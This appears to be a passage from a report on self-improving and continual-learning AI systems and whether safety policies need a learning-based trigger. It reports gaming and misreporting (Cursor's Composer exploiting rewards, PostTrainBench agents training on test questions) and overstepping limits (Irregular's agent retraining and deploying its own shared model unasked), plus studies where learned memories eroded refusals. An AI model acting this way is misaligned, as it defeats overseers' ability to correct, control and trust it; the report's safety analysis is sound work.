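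*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that another self-editing agent, SICA, improved from 17% to 53% on a different selection of SWE-bench tasks. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists "Agent Framework Saturation" as its critical negative result, which suggests that rewriting the program around a fixed model eventually stops helping. Zhang and colleagues likewise name the frozen model as the main limit on their agent. They hope later versions will also rewrite their own training code and update the model.

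### Self-rewriting agents in 2026

The Huxley-Gödel Machine changed how the software picks an agent to modify, basing the choice on how well an agent's descendants have done, because an agent with a mediocre score may still produce excellent successors. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept this method and gave the agent better evidence about its mistakes. The agent can compare its attempts at two different tasks to find a recurring fault, or compare its attempt at one task with an attempt by an agent from another branch of the family tree.

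Liu and colleagues ran both methods with the same open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and allowed each 24 modifications and 200 test attempts. They also tested the agents that had evolved on Polyglot, without further changes, on two benchmarks not used in their evolution.

| Test | First agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
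| Polyglot, about 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro (not practised) | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (not practised) | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The Mendel Gödel Machine's Polyglot run took about 40 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and its SWE-bench run took about 96 hours. A small company could afford either run.

Some of these differences are small. On 60 tasks, going from 68.3% to 78.3% means solving 47 instead of 41. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran too few repetitions to know how much the results would vary. The Polyglot gain is too large to dismiss as random variation, and the evolved agent scored 93.3% on the full set of 225 tasks. With a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same agent reached 96.9%.

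Polyglot therefore has little room left to show further progress. SWE-bench Verified is not much better, since the strongest commercial models had passed 80% on the full benchmark by the end of 2025. The agents' scores on SWE-bench Pro leave more room for improvement, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine's changes slightly reduced the score there. So an agent can get much better at the test it practises on without getting better at harder work.

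Researchers are also letting agents change some of the parts that had stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues' agent couldn't change the rules for choosing parents or keeping an archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that a newer system, Hyperagents, can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. If a company sold an agent like that, a customer's copy could differ within hours from the version the company had tested.

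### Why computer security is a likely place for large gains

Someone worried about weak learners can point out that the biggest improvements came where software could check the answers, and that computer security is such an area. A computer can usually tell whether an attack on a copy of a program worked. An AI system could practise on copies of open-source software thousands of times without anyone noticing. Looking for flaws to fix also takes many of the same skills as looking for flaws to exploit.

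Liu and colleagues ran their agents in containers with no network access, and they warn that without this isolation their method could help people create malicious software or exploit vulnerable systems. The warning is reasonable, but they didn't measure hacking skill, so they are inferring it from coding skill. Attacks on real organisations are also harder to practise than coding, because defenders may notice repeated failures and fix the flaw.

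An AI system would have more trouble teaching itself to make biological weapons, because a computer can't predict whether a new pathogen would spread, and laboratory experiments are slow and expensive. J-Zero shows that models can improve at tasks without a definite right answer, but judging a piece of writing is much easier than predicting what a virus will do in a human body. A learning trigger would therefore be easier to justify for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, at least until AI systems can run many experiments by themselves.

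### How much depends on the model and the checker

A sceptic can reply that none of the language models started weak, because their developers had already trained them on vast amounts of human text, and that teaching themselves improved them only modestly. The first agent in Liu and colleagues' SWE-bench experiment scored 68.3%, well above the 50.0% that the Darwin Gödel Machine reached in 2025 after two weeks of rewriting itself. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different tasks, but a year of ordinary progress in models seems to have raised scores more than the whole self-improvement run did.

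Weak models also have trouble improving themselves. They gained least from Absolute Zero, and the 9-billion-parameter model in Fan and colleagues' experiment selected an edit that reduced its own accuracy to zero. Liu and colleagues warn that better evidence helps only if the model can identify why it failed.

This is the best reason to doubt that a truly weak language model could teach itself to be dangerous. It is less reassuring about a strong model that performs badly because it has poor tools or has never practised a particular skill. A capability test could give both models the same low score, even though only the strong one has much to gain from practice.

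The sceptic also argues that people still build the checkers. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as self-improving if the process runs without continuous human supervision, even if it relies on outside teachers or automatic checks. By this definition, a self-improving system may have much less learning autonomy than its name suggests. The Darwin Gödel Machine chose its own changes, but people chose the tasks, wrote the tests and set the rules for what to keep.

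But the need for a checker is hardly an obstacle for a product like the weak coding assistant, because checkers built by people can still be common and inexpensive. Anyone can download a Python interpreter, and most software projects already have tests that show whether a change works. The assistant also gets feedback when programmers accept or reject its suggestions.

These experiments also count against using the degree of autonomy alone as a trigger. R-Zero set its own questions and marked its own answers, and it gained a few points before its scores fell. The Darwin Gödel Machine had less control over its own learning and more than doubled its scores. A developer would learn more about how far a system could improve by asking how capable its underlying model is and how reliable its feedback will be.

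### Why a plateau may not help

Nearly all of these systems eventually slowed down, levelled off or got worse. That makes unlimited improvement less likely, but the level a system reaches matters more than whether it stops improving. AlphaGo Zero's progress slowed only after it had become far better at Go than any human. R-Zero's largest model stalled at an average of about 49 on maths tests, a level that poses no threat.

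Nobody has a good way to predict where a system's learning will level off. Chu and colleagues changed that point considerably just by letting the Judge learn, and Liu and colleagues changed it by showing the agent a second attempt. A developer who has seen one learning method level off can't assume that the next one will level off at the same point.

The plateaus also tend to follow rapid gains. R-Zero's models made most of their gains in the first quarter of training, and the Mendel Gödel Machine went from solving half of the Polyglot tasks to solving nearly all of them in less than two days. A system that learned this fast between two assessments three months apart could look stable at the second one.

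### Whether any system has learned its way past a threshold

None of these experiments shows a system starting below a safety policy's capability threshold and teaching itself to exceed it. AlphaGo Zero improved the most, but no safety policy has a threshold for Go. The language models and coding agents improved at maths, writing and programming, but their developers didn't test whether the systems had also become better at cyberattacks or at helping someone make a weapon.

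The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that self-directed learning can't make a weak system dangerous. Researchers have mostly tested self-teaching on small models in isolated environments, where a dangerous result was unlikely and nobody was looking for one. Sheth and colleagues also note that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely deployed, so there have been few chances to see what one would do outside a laboratory.

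Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met its threshold for automated research is the closest real case, but it isn't an example of a weak system becoming dangerous through self-directed learning. The company's models were already among the strongest in the world, and people trained and released each new version.

A more direct experiment would start with a model that is clearly below a threshold for cyberattacks. Researchers would give it an isolated network, software that checks whether an attack has worked, and several weeks to practise without help. They would then repeat the original test and compare the model's gain with that of a copy that had not practised. They could also vary the strength of the starting model to find out how weak a system can be and still become dangerous through practice. The developer of the coding assistant could run a smaller version of this experiment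 before release, using the same kind of feedback the assistant will get from programmers.

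## What happens to deployed systems that keep learning

The weak coding assistant is hypothetical, but some real products learn from use. Companies could reasonably put off deciding on a learning trigger if these products learn very little, but if they learn a lot, it matters whether the learning makes them more dangerous.

By late 2026, most released systems that kept learning did so by storing text. At least one company also updated its models' weights from live use, in a process run by engineers. No one has documented a case of these products teaching themselves a dangerous new skill. The evidence that learning weakens safeguards is much stronger. In experiments, agents became more willing to carry out harmful requests after learning only from harmless work.

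### What released products carry forward

Pacchiardi and colleagues write that memory features are already in wide use, while changes to weights after release are still under research. Transformer compares a chatbot that relies on stored notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on himself.

Coding agents also read instruction files, which tell them how to work on a project, and skill files, which hold reusable procedures. If a company lets an agent edit these files, the agent can write down a lesson one day and read it as an instruction the next.

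*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys 683 papers on agents that learn in these ways and on related systems. It points out that harmless information can become unsafe when an agent reuses it more widely. Suppose an agent notes that a program's tests passed only after the agent switched off a security check. The note is accurate and may be useful. But if the agent turns it into a general rule for getting tests to pass, it will switch off checks in projects whose owners never agreed to that.

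Someone can delete a harmful document from a system's memory, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay points out, but before anyone finds it, the agent may have summarised it in a skill file or passed the lesson to another agent. Chen and colleagues found little research on how to repair these copies, or on whether the problem returns once the agent starts learning again.

The weights of most released models still don't change during use. S&P Global (2026) reported this in February, and an October survey by Chen and colleagues described deployed language models as "largely static". No leading developer is known to have released a general-purpose model that keeps updating its own weights as people use it. Radical Ventures says the company Writer sells models that periodically incorporate recent insights into their weights, but this is weak evidence because Radical Ventures is an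 investor in Writer.

### Cursor's models

The best-documented exception is Cursor, whose updates are so frequent that learning and releasing new versions are already hard to tell apart. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next action and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor releases a version, records which suggestions programmers accept, and trains the next version on the results. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

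In a simplified version of the training, the model earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, loses 0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and gets nothing if it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for making a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Through this kind of training, Tab learned, in part, when not to make a suggestion. It made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

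Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from people's use of the current model.
2. Its software converts users' reactions into rewards.
3. The training process adjusts all the model's weights.
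4. The company runs the new version through a set of tests and releases it if the results are good.

In a comparison between versions, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest and fall well short of the rapid rise that supporters of a learning trigger worry about.

Composer resembles the weak coding assistant in learning from programmers' reactions, but it has little learning autonomy because engineers choose the rewards and each version has to pass tests before release. Cursor's process also weakens the objection that nobody can test a system that changes several times a day, at least when the tests are quick. But Jackson and colleagues describe these tests as a check for regressions, which would not reveal that a model had become better at breaking into computers. To detect that, a developer would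 also have to test for dangerous skills.

### Bad habits from live feedback

Cursor also found that Composer had learned to exploit its rewards, which researchers call reward hacking. Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file, and the training software originally discarded any example with an invalid call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

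In another case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The share of responses containing edits fell until Cursor found the problem through monitoring and engineers changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real users than in simulated tasks, because people notice when their work isn't getting done. This is persuasive for broken tool calls and missing edits, but less so for harmful requests, where the user has no reason to complain when the model complies.

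### An agent that retrained its own model

Cursor decides when to train its models. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the security company Irregular in September 2026, reports controlled experiments in which an agent made that decision. Irregular gave a coding agent a routine maintenance job on an application that used the same model as the agent. Nobody told the agent to train anything, but it retrained the shared model and deployed the new version, including for future copies of itself.

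Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when a simpler repair was available. They were less reliable at completing the whole update than at proposing it. Irregular also found that this kind of retraining could cause a model to stop refusing something it had learned to refuse.

The experiments used an artificial system, so they don't show how often this happens in practice. But they reveal a gap in rules that depend on whether a company sells a product as a learning system, because a company could call its model frozen while giving an agent all the permissions it needs to change the model. Irregular recommends that companies decide in advance whether an agent may modify the model, and that they evaluate and approve any new version. A learning trigger could likewise apply whenever a system has the access it needs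 to change itself, whether or not anyone intends it to.

### Research on updating weights after release

Researchers are also trying to make weight updates a normal part of how a model works. In a 2025 method from MIT called SEAL, short for Self-Adapting Language Models, a model writes its own training material. Given a new passage, the model writes implications and restatements of it, then trains on them. A separate process rewards the model for material that leads to better answers.

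In one test of SEAL, a model had to answer questions about passages it could no longer see. Its accuracy was 33.5% after training on the passages alone, and 47.0% after also training on text the model had written itself. But as the model trained on more passages, it got worse at questions about earlier ones, so SEAL had not solved catastrophic forgetting.

Google's nested learning, also from 2025, addresses forgetting more directly. It treats a model as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. The fast parts adapt to recent text while the slow parts preserve older knowledge, so new information is less likely to overwrite it. Google built a small demonstration model called Hope, which did better than standard models of similar size on language tests and at finding details in long texts.

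These results make weight-based learning in products more plausible, but they cover only knowledge and general ability. They don't show how months of such learning would affect a model's refusals.

### Agents that become less safe as they learn

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent's self-improvement can lead to harmful results that nobody intended, which they call "misevolution". They looked for it in changes to the agent's weights, memory, tools and workflows.

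To study changes to weights, Shao and colleagues examined models trained with Absolute Zero and found that the training improved the models' coding and maths but also made them less safe. They repeated the training on two of the models, checking every 10 steps for 200 steps, and found that safety declined gradually. The problems the models wrote for themselves during training contained nothing explicitly harmful. However, some of the models were base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants, so they had less safety training to lose.

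A more worrying case was SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising tasks related to its recent failures. It originally refused some harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. After training itself, it carried out those instructions and no longer avoided the websites.

In the memory experiment, a coding agent running the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote down useful strategies. Shao and colleagues then put those strategies in its prompt and asked it for malicious code. In the workflow experiment, software spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps another agent used, keeping changes that raised the agent's score on harmless programming exercises. The table gives both experiments' results on the same set of malicious requests, with and without a short safety instruction.

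| What changed | Response to malicious requests | Before learning | After learning | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Produced harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Produced harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The drop in refusals in the memory experiment overstates the practical harm. After the agent had learned, a quarter of the requests led to neither a refusal nor harmful code that worked. Even so, the agent's success rate rose from less than 1% to about 20%, even though its weights did not change.

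The new workflow generated three answers and selected the best, which is a sensible way to solve programming exercises. With malicious requests, however, it tended to select more detailed answers, which could also be more harmful.

### A sudden change after one good review

Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of conversations between a customer service agent and its users, and tested the agent on ten questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable at first, then suddenly became much less safe at round 60. Shortly before, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it had apparently learned to offer refunds to get good reviews.

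Ten questions are too few to measure the size of the change precisely. Still, the change was so sudden that a test at round 50 would have given no warning, which makes it hard to predict when an evaluation will stop being valid. A developer could reduce the risk by testing both on a schedule and after unusual events, such as a high rating for something that violates company policy.

In a larger test, Shao and colleagues wrote memories for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, put what had earned good feedback in the past ahead of the interests of the user or company in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the memories. The researchers designed the memories to reward bad shortcuts, so the test shows that such memories can cause this behavior, but not how often they arise in ordinary use.

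The evidence on tools is harder to interpret. Shao and colleagues gave each of eight models 25 pairs of tasks, in which the model could create a tool for the first task and reuse it in the second. In the second task, the models behaved unsafely in 56% to 76% of cases, depending on the model. But the researchers didn't report a comparison with agents that wrote a new tool each time, so much of this may be ordinary insecure programming. Learning adds to the problem because the agent saves the faulty tool and keeps using it.

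### Harmless experience and harmful requests

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, a separate group (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the effect of memory in more models. They let agents build up experience on harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful tasks and measured how often the agents carried them out. The models' weights stayed fixed throughout.

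When the agents learned from a fixed set of past tasks, all seven models became less safe on all three benchmarks. Harmful behaviour rose by 1.8 to 14 percentage points.

Longer prompts can also make a model behave differently, so the extra text might have been responsible. To check this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the stored experience with extra general instructions of the same length. This table gives the share of harmful browser tasks that agents completed when they had kept learning as they worked:

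| Model | No experience | With experience | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The extra instructions had little effect, so most of the increase must come from the content of the memories. Retrieving more memories at once also made GPT-4o less safe, even though each memory was harmless. In most of the agents Zhao and colleagues tracked over time, the damage appeared early, and none recovered its original level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline.

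The memories mostly recorded how to get things done. An agent that has stored hundreds of examples of completing tasks, and none of declining one, has many precedents for carrying out the next request.

Some of the increase came from agents becoming more competent. Zhao and colleagues inspected cases that had changed from safe to unsafe and found that some memories had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly, which let it complete a task it had previously failed. This accounted for 18% to 39% of such cases on the household benchmark, depending on the model. Those agents had been safe partly because they couldn't complete the task, and a small practical lesson was enough to remove that protection. This supports the warning about weak systems from advocates of a learning-autonomy trigger, although the agents had learned formatting rather than a dangerous skill.

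The choice of model mattered more than learning in some comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed fewer harmful browser tasks after learning than any other model did before learning. A developer who considered only whether a system learns could therefore reject a fairly safe learning system in favour of a less safe frozen one.

All of these models were released in 2025 or earlier, and later ones may treat memories more critically. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses the measure from *Your Agent May Misevolve* in experiments on memory and also tests how agents reuse tools.

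The experiments give little support to a trigger based on the degree of learning autonomy. In Zhao and colleagues' study, safety declined even though people chose the tasks and designed the memory system. The experiments give much stronger support to retesting refusals, which can change without capability tests detecting it.

### How a narrow lesson can spread

When learning changes a model's weights, what it learns about one thing can affect apparently unrelated behaviour. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in conversations that have nothing to do with programming, an effect they call emergent misalignment. The same weights contribute to many kinds of behaviour, so an adjustment that makes one more likely can make others more likely too.

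Training effects can also spread harmlessly. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that brought up goblins more often after its developer rewarded a "nerdy" personality. They also cite evidence that training on computer code improves reasoning in ordinary language. A developer therefore has to test more than the skill a product is supposed to be learning, because an assistant that learns from programmers might also change how it talks about medicine.

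Emergent misalignment only partly explains misevolution. In the best-known experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers deliberately trained models on bad examples, whereas the agents that Shao and colleagues studied mostly learned from ordinary tasks. Emergent misalignment also can't explain misevolution in agents whose weights don't change, as in the memory experiments.

### Learning that makes a system safer

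An agent can also learn to refuse. Zhao and colleagues tested agents on a mixture of harmless and harmful tasks, as a released product would encounter. Storing examples of refusals reduced unsafe behaviour, even when the agents also stored examples of carrying out harmful tasks. But it also made the agents refuse harmless requests more often. A company whose customers complained might be tempted to delete the stored refusals, which would bring back the unsafe behaviour.

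Shao and colleagues had some success with simple corrections. Telling agents to treat memories as references and make their own decisions reduced the share of harmful choices in the customer service, sales, medicine and finance cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. In another test, they hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. An instruction to check for safety first raised the best model's refusal rate from 7% to 69%.

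Safety was harder to restore when self-improvement had changed a model's weights. A round of safety training after self-improvement raised one Absolute Zero model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its score before self-improvement. A developer who has kept a copy of the original model can go back to it, but would lose whatever useful things the model has learned since.

Models might eventually help with such repairs. In a further experiment, Fan and colleagues overwrote one block of weights in a copy of their 27-billion-parameter model with random noise. They then gave the copy to the original model, telling it only that some values were corrupted. The model found the damage and restored the copy to 83% of the original accuracy on image tasks that it had not used in the repair. However, a block of noise that stops a model from working is probably much easier to find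 than a slight change that makes it refuse less often.

Live use can also expose faults that nobody thought to test for. Cursor discovered Composer's broken tool calls because the model was learning from real work, and Cursor's engineers could correct the reward within the same short cycle. With a frozen model, a fault that users found would remain until the next version. Learning from live use only has this advantage if someone looks for the fault and can measure it, which is easier for failed edits than for misuse.

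### How soon this will matter

Researchers who disagree about when continual learning will arrive often mean different kinds of learning. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik estimate that a machine that learns as broadly as a child is decades away, whereas Barez's more cautious timing concerns changes to the weights of the most advanced models.

*When Memories Get Good* predicts that a practical form of continual learning will become "quite useful over 2026 and 2027" without any theoretical breakthrough, because models are getting better at writing useful notes and at finding information in long texts. Developers already have a reason to train models to write better notes, because an agent on a long task has to summarise its work when it fills its context window, the text it can consider at once. Writing a good summary for the next stage of a task takes much the same skill as writing a good memory.

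*Are we in a continual learning overhang?* argues that weight-based learning may also be closer than people assume. Current models store a huge amount of knowledge in their weights and can read hundreds of pages at once, but nothing they read during use passes into the weights. If a method like SEAL or nested learning could reliably transfer what they read into the weights, models could improve quickly because the other parts already exist. The experiment by Fan and colleagues gives this view some support, but forgetting remains an obstacle, and results from small research models are weak evidence about the largest commercial ones.

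The forecast about memory has held up best so far, since products with memories and skill files are already common. It also matters most for deciding whether to act now. A policy for machines that learn like children could wait, perhaps for decades, but taking notes has already changed how an agent behaves. Its refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points after three rounds.

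## Measuring how well a system learns on its own

Before releasing a system, a developer could test a copy as it practises to find out whether practice will weaken the system's refusals, as it did for Shao and colleagues' coding agent. A learning trigger depends on such measurements because evaluators can't apply it unless they agree on how well a system learns.

### What a learning curve contains

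Evaluators draw a learning curve by testing a system before it practises and at intervals during practice. The curve shows the system's starting level, how fast it improves and where it levels off. Evaluators can also measure retention (how much it keeps after a break), transfer (how much it improves at skills it hasn't practised) and how much help it needed from people.

These invented scores are for three systems on a hacking test marked out of 100:

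| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 60 | 20 | 15 |
| After 10 hours | 62 | 50 | 20 |
| After 100 hours | 62 | 55 | 70 |
| A month later, without practice | 61 | 30 | 69 |
| Gain on a related skill | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| Corrections from people | 0 | 40 | 0 |

System A is the poorest learner, although it looks the most dangerous in an ordinary capability test. It had less room to improve than the others, but it gained only 2 of the 40 points available, while System C gained 55 of 85.

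System B improves fastest at first and then forgets most of what it learned. Retention is the share of the gain that remains:

(later score − starting score) / (score after practice − starting score)

This is 29% (10/35) for System B and 98% (54/55) for System C. If the dangerous level were 65, only System C would reach it, but an evaluator who stopped after ten hours would have worried about System B.

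Human help is the hardest of these to measure. Counting corrections misses larger contributions, such as writing the software that checks whether an attack worked. Evaluators could instead repeat the practice several times, each time removing people from one job: choosing the tasks, setting the goals, judging the results or deciding which changes to keep. If the system improves just as much when no person chooses its tasks, it can do that job itself. It isn't obvious how to combine the four results into one autonomy score, but a developer may not need one.

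### Efficiency in acquiring skills

François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC-AGI tests, thinks that skill is a poor measure of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can buy almost any amount of skill at one task with enough data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. For a single task, a simplified version of his formula is

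efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at a new game, but one needs ten rounds and the other ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

Efficiency is a less natural measure of danger. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go even though it learned very inefficiently, needing millions of games. A system that needed a million attempts to learn how to break into a program could afterwards be just as dangerous as one that needed only a few. Efficiency matters more when each attempt uses a lot of resources or might alert someone.

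*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also points out that the definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals. A system could therefore learn very efficiently but have little learning autonomy.

### Games without instructions

Chollet's latest test, ARC-AGI-3, does require a system to work out its own goals. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released it in March 2026. Each game shows a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player isn't told the rules or what counts as winning, and has to experiment, work out how the game responds, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. Later levels combine lessons from earlier ones.

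The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so that knowledge of the world gives little advantage. The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the test only if at least two of them finished every level. The human baseline for a level comes from someone in the middle of the ranking, such as the third-best of the four or five people who completed it. If the baseline is *h* actions and an AI system takes *a*, its score for the level is

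(*h* / *a*)²

with a cap slightly above human efficiency. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. A system that matched the baseline on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 6/15, or 40%. If it used twice as many actions as the baseline on those levels, it would score 10%.

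*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) predicted that this scoring would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn. However, the comparison covers only actions in the game, so a system can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, and a full run of the test with one leading model cost about $26,000.

### From under 1% to 100%

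That model was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which greatly improved on earlier results in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results the foundation released on December 4.

| Results from | Model | Standard set-up | With an adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
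| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep during a game. The adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It turned the games into logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them.

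Much cheaper systems can also do well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that runs an open model on a single graphics chip, without internet access. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the foundation's competition in nine hours. The agent saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in its own files. Frieder did not train the model's weights on the test games.

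These results are strong evidence that frozen models can learn unfamiliar games. But a model can score 100% and retain nothing it learned once the game ends, so a trigger based on this score would apply to the best models whether or not they kept learning after release. The score is better evidence of what a model might do if its developer let it retain what it learns.

Critics also doubt that skill at these games carries over to ordinary work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that such tests may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive but expects it to have many problems with open-ended, real-world tasks and to do best where answers are easy to verify. Answers are easy to verify in parts of computer security, so his doubts are less reassuring there than in medicine or management.

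### Testing the parts of a learner

A single score doesn't show which of a system's learning abilities are weak. Dupoux and colleagues therefore propose unit tests of individual abilities and integration tests of how those abilities work together.

The proposed unit tests would cover three abilities: learning to recognise things from a few observations, adapting to a new task after a few attempts with only occasional feedback, and switching between ways of learning when the surroundings change.

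Evaluators could show a coding assistant a few files in an unfamiliar programming language and test what patterns it had noticed. They could set it a task and tell it only whether the finished program worked. They could also change a software library's behavior halfway through a job to see whether the assistant read the documentation instead of repeating what used to work.

In an integration test, evaluators would compare how much experience people and machines need to learn something new. For example, they could count the attempts each needs to learn a video game, or the hours of exposure each needs to reach a child's level in a language. ARC-AGI-3 is close to the video game test, although it counts actions instead of attempts.

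Unit tests could be especially useful for a safety policy because they might identify a system that lacks only one part. If an assistant adapts quickly but can't tell when it is failing, adding a reliable checker may suddenly improve it. But Dupoux and colleagues intended the tests to guide research, and they don't set pass marks or propose tests of dangerous skills.

### Agents that train other models

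PostTrainBench, a benchmark led by researchers in Tübingen, Germany, measures whether an agent can improve a model. The agent receives a small language model that has learned only to predict text, along with one Nvidia H100 chip and ten hours. It has to raise the model's score on a chosen test, in a subject such as maths, programming or medical advice, by finding its own data and choosing its own training method. The researchers compare the result with the version of the same model that its developer trained to follow instructions.

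In results from March 2026, the best agent's models averaged 23.2%, and the developers' versions averaged 51.1%. But on one narrow task, using software tools, an agent trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to score 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The agent had the advantage of concentrating on a single test, while Google had to make a model for general use. However, Google had far more time and computing power. Agents have improved a great deal since March, so the 23.2% average probably understates what current ones can do.

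Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting a model that someone else had already trained. Evaluators who looked only at the final score would have mistaken this for skill at training models.

PostTrainBench measures an agent's ability to build a successor, since the agent's own weights don't change. It tests self-improvement only if the agent is allowed to train and use a copy of itself, as Irregular's agent did with the model it shared. It also covers only one round of training. Yang and colleagues require self-improvement to be continuous, with each round building on the last, and a ten-hour test can't establish that.

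### Learning across a series of tasks

Other benchmarks test whether an agent gets better as it works through many tasks, which is closer to how people would use a coding assistant. StreamBench (2024) gives an agent one problem at a time in areas such as database queries, programming and medical diagnosis, and tells it only whether each answer was right. Agents that kept a memory of past answers usually did better than the same models without one, and keeping only the correct answers worked better than keeping all of them.

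LifelongAgentBench (2025) tests agents on tasks in databases, an operating system and a store of linked facts, with later tasks drawing on skills from earlier ones. Showing agents their past successes helped only up to a point, because irrelevant examples used up the limited amount of text the model could consider at once. Models now handle much longer texts, so this limit is probably higher now.

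The comparison with a memoryless copy is the most useful part of these designs. If the tasks get easier towards the end, both the agent and the copy will improve, and only the difference between them is evidence of learning. Evaluators should also vary the order of the tasks, because an agent may learn much more when easy ones come first. Zhao and colleagues found that agents can become more willing to do harm during the same kind of practice, but neither benchmark tests for this.

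### When prior knowledge looks like learning

A system may seem to learn quickly because it already knows the answer. The ARC Prize Foundation found signs of this in its two earlier tests, which used static puzzles. The puzzles use numbers to stand for colours. In its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 correctly described 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt included neither the colours nor the name of the test. The foundation concluded that its puzzles were well represented in the model's training data.

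Secret test questions don't fully solve this. A developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions, which makes the secret ones mostly familiar. For this reason, the foundation made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones. Even so, a rise from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months could reflect better learning, more practice on similar games during training, or both.

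For some safety decisions, it hardly matters whether a system learned a skill or recalled it from training. If a coding assistant becomes good at hacking after an hour of practice, its users can get that skill from it either way. The distinction matters more for forecasting how far the system will improve, because a system that is only recalling what it knows will stop improving when it has nothing left to recall, while one that is learning may continue. Evaluators could separate the two by including tasks that depend on software written after the model's training ended.

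### Systems that hold back

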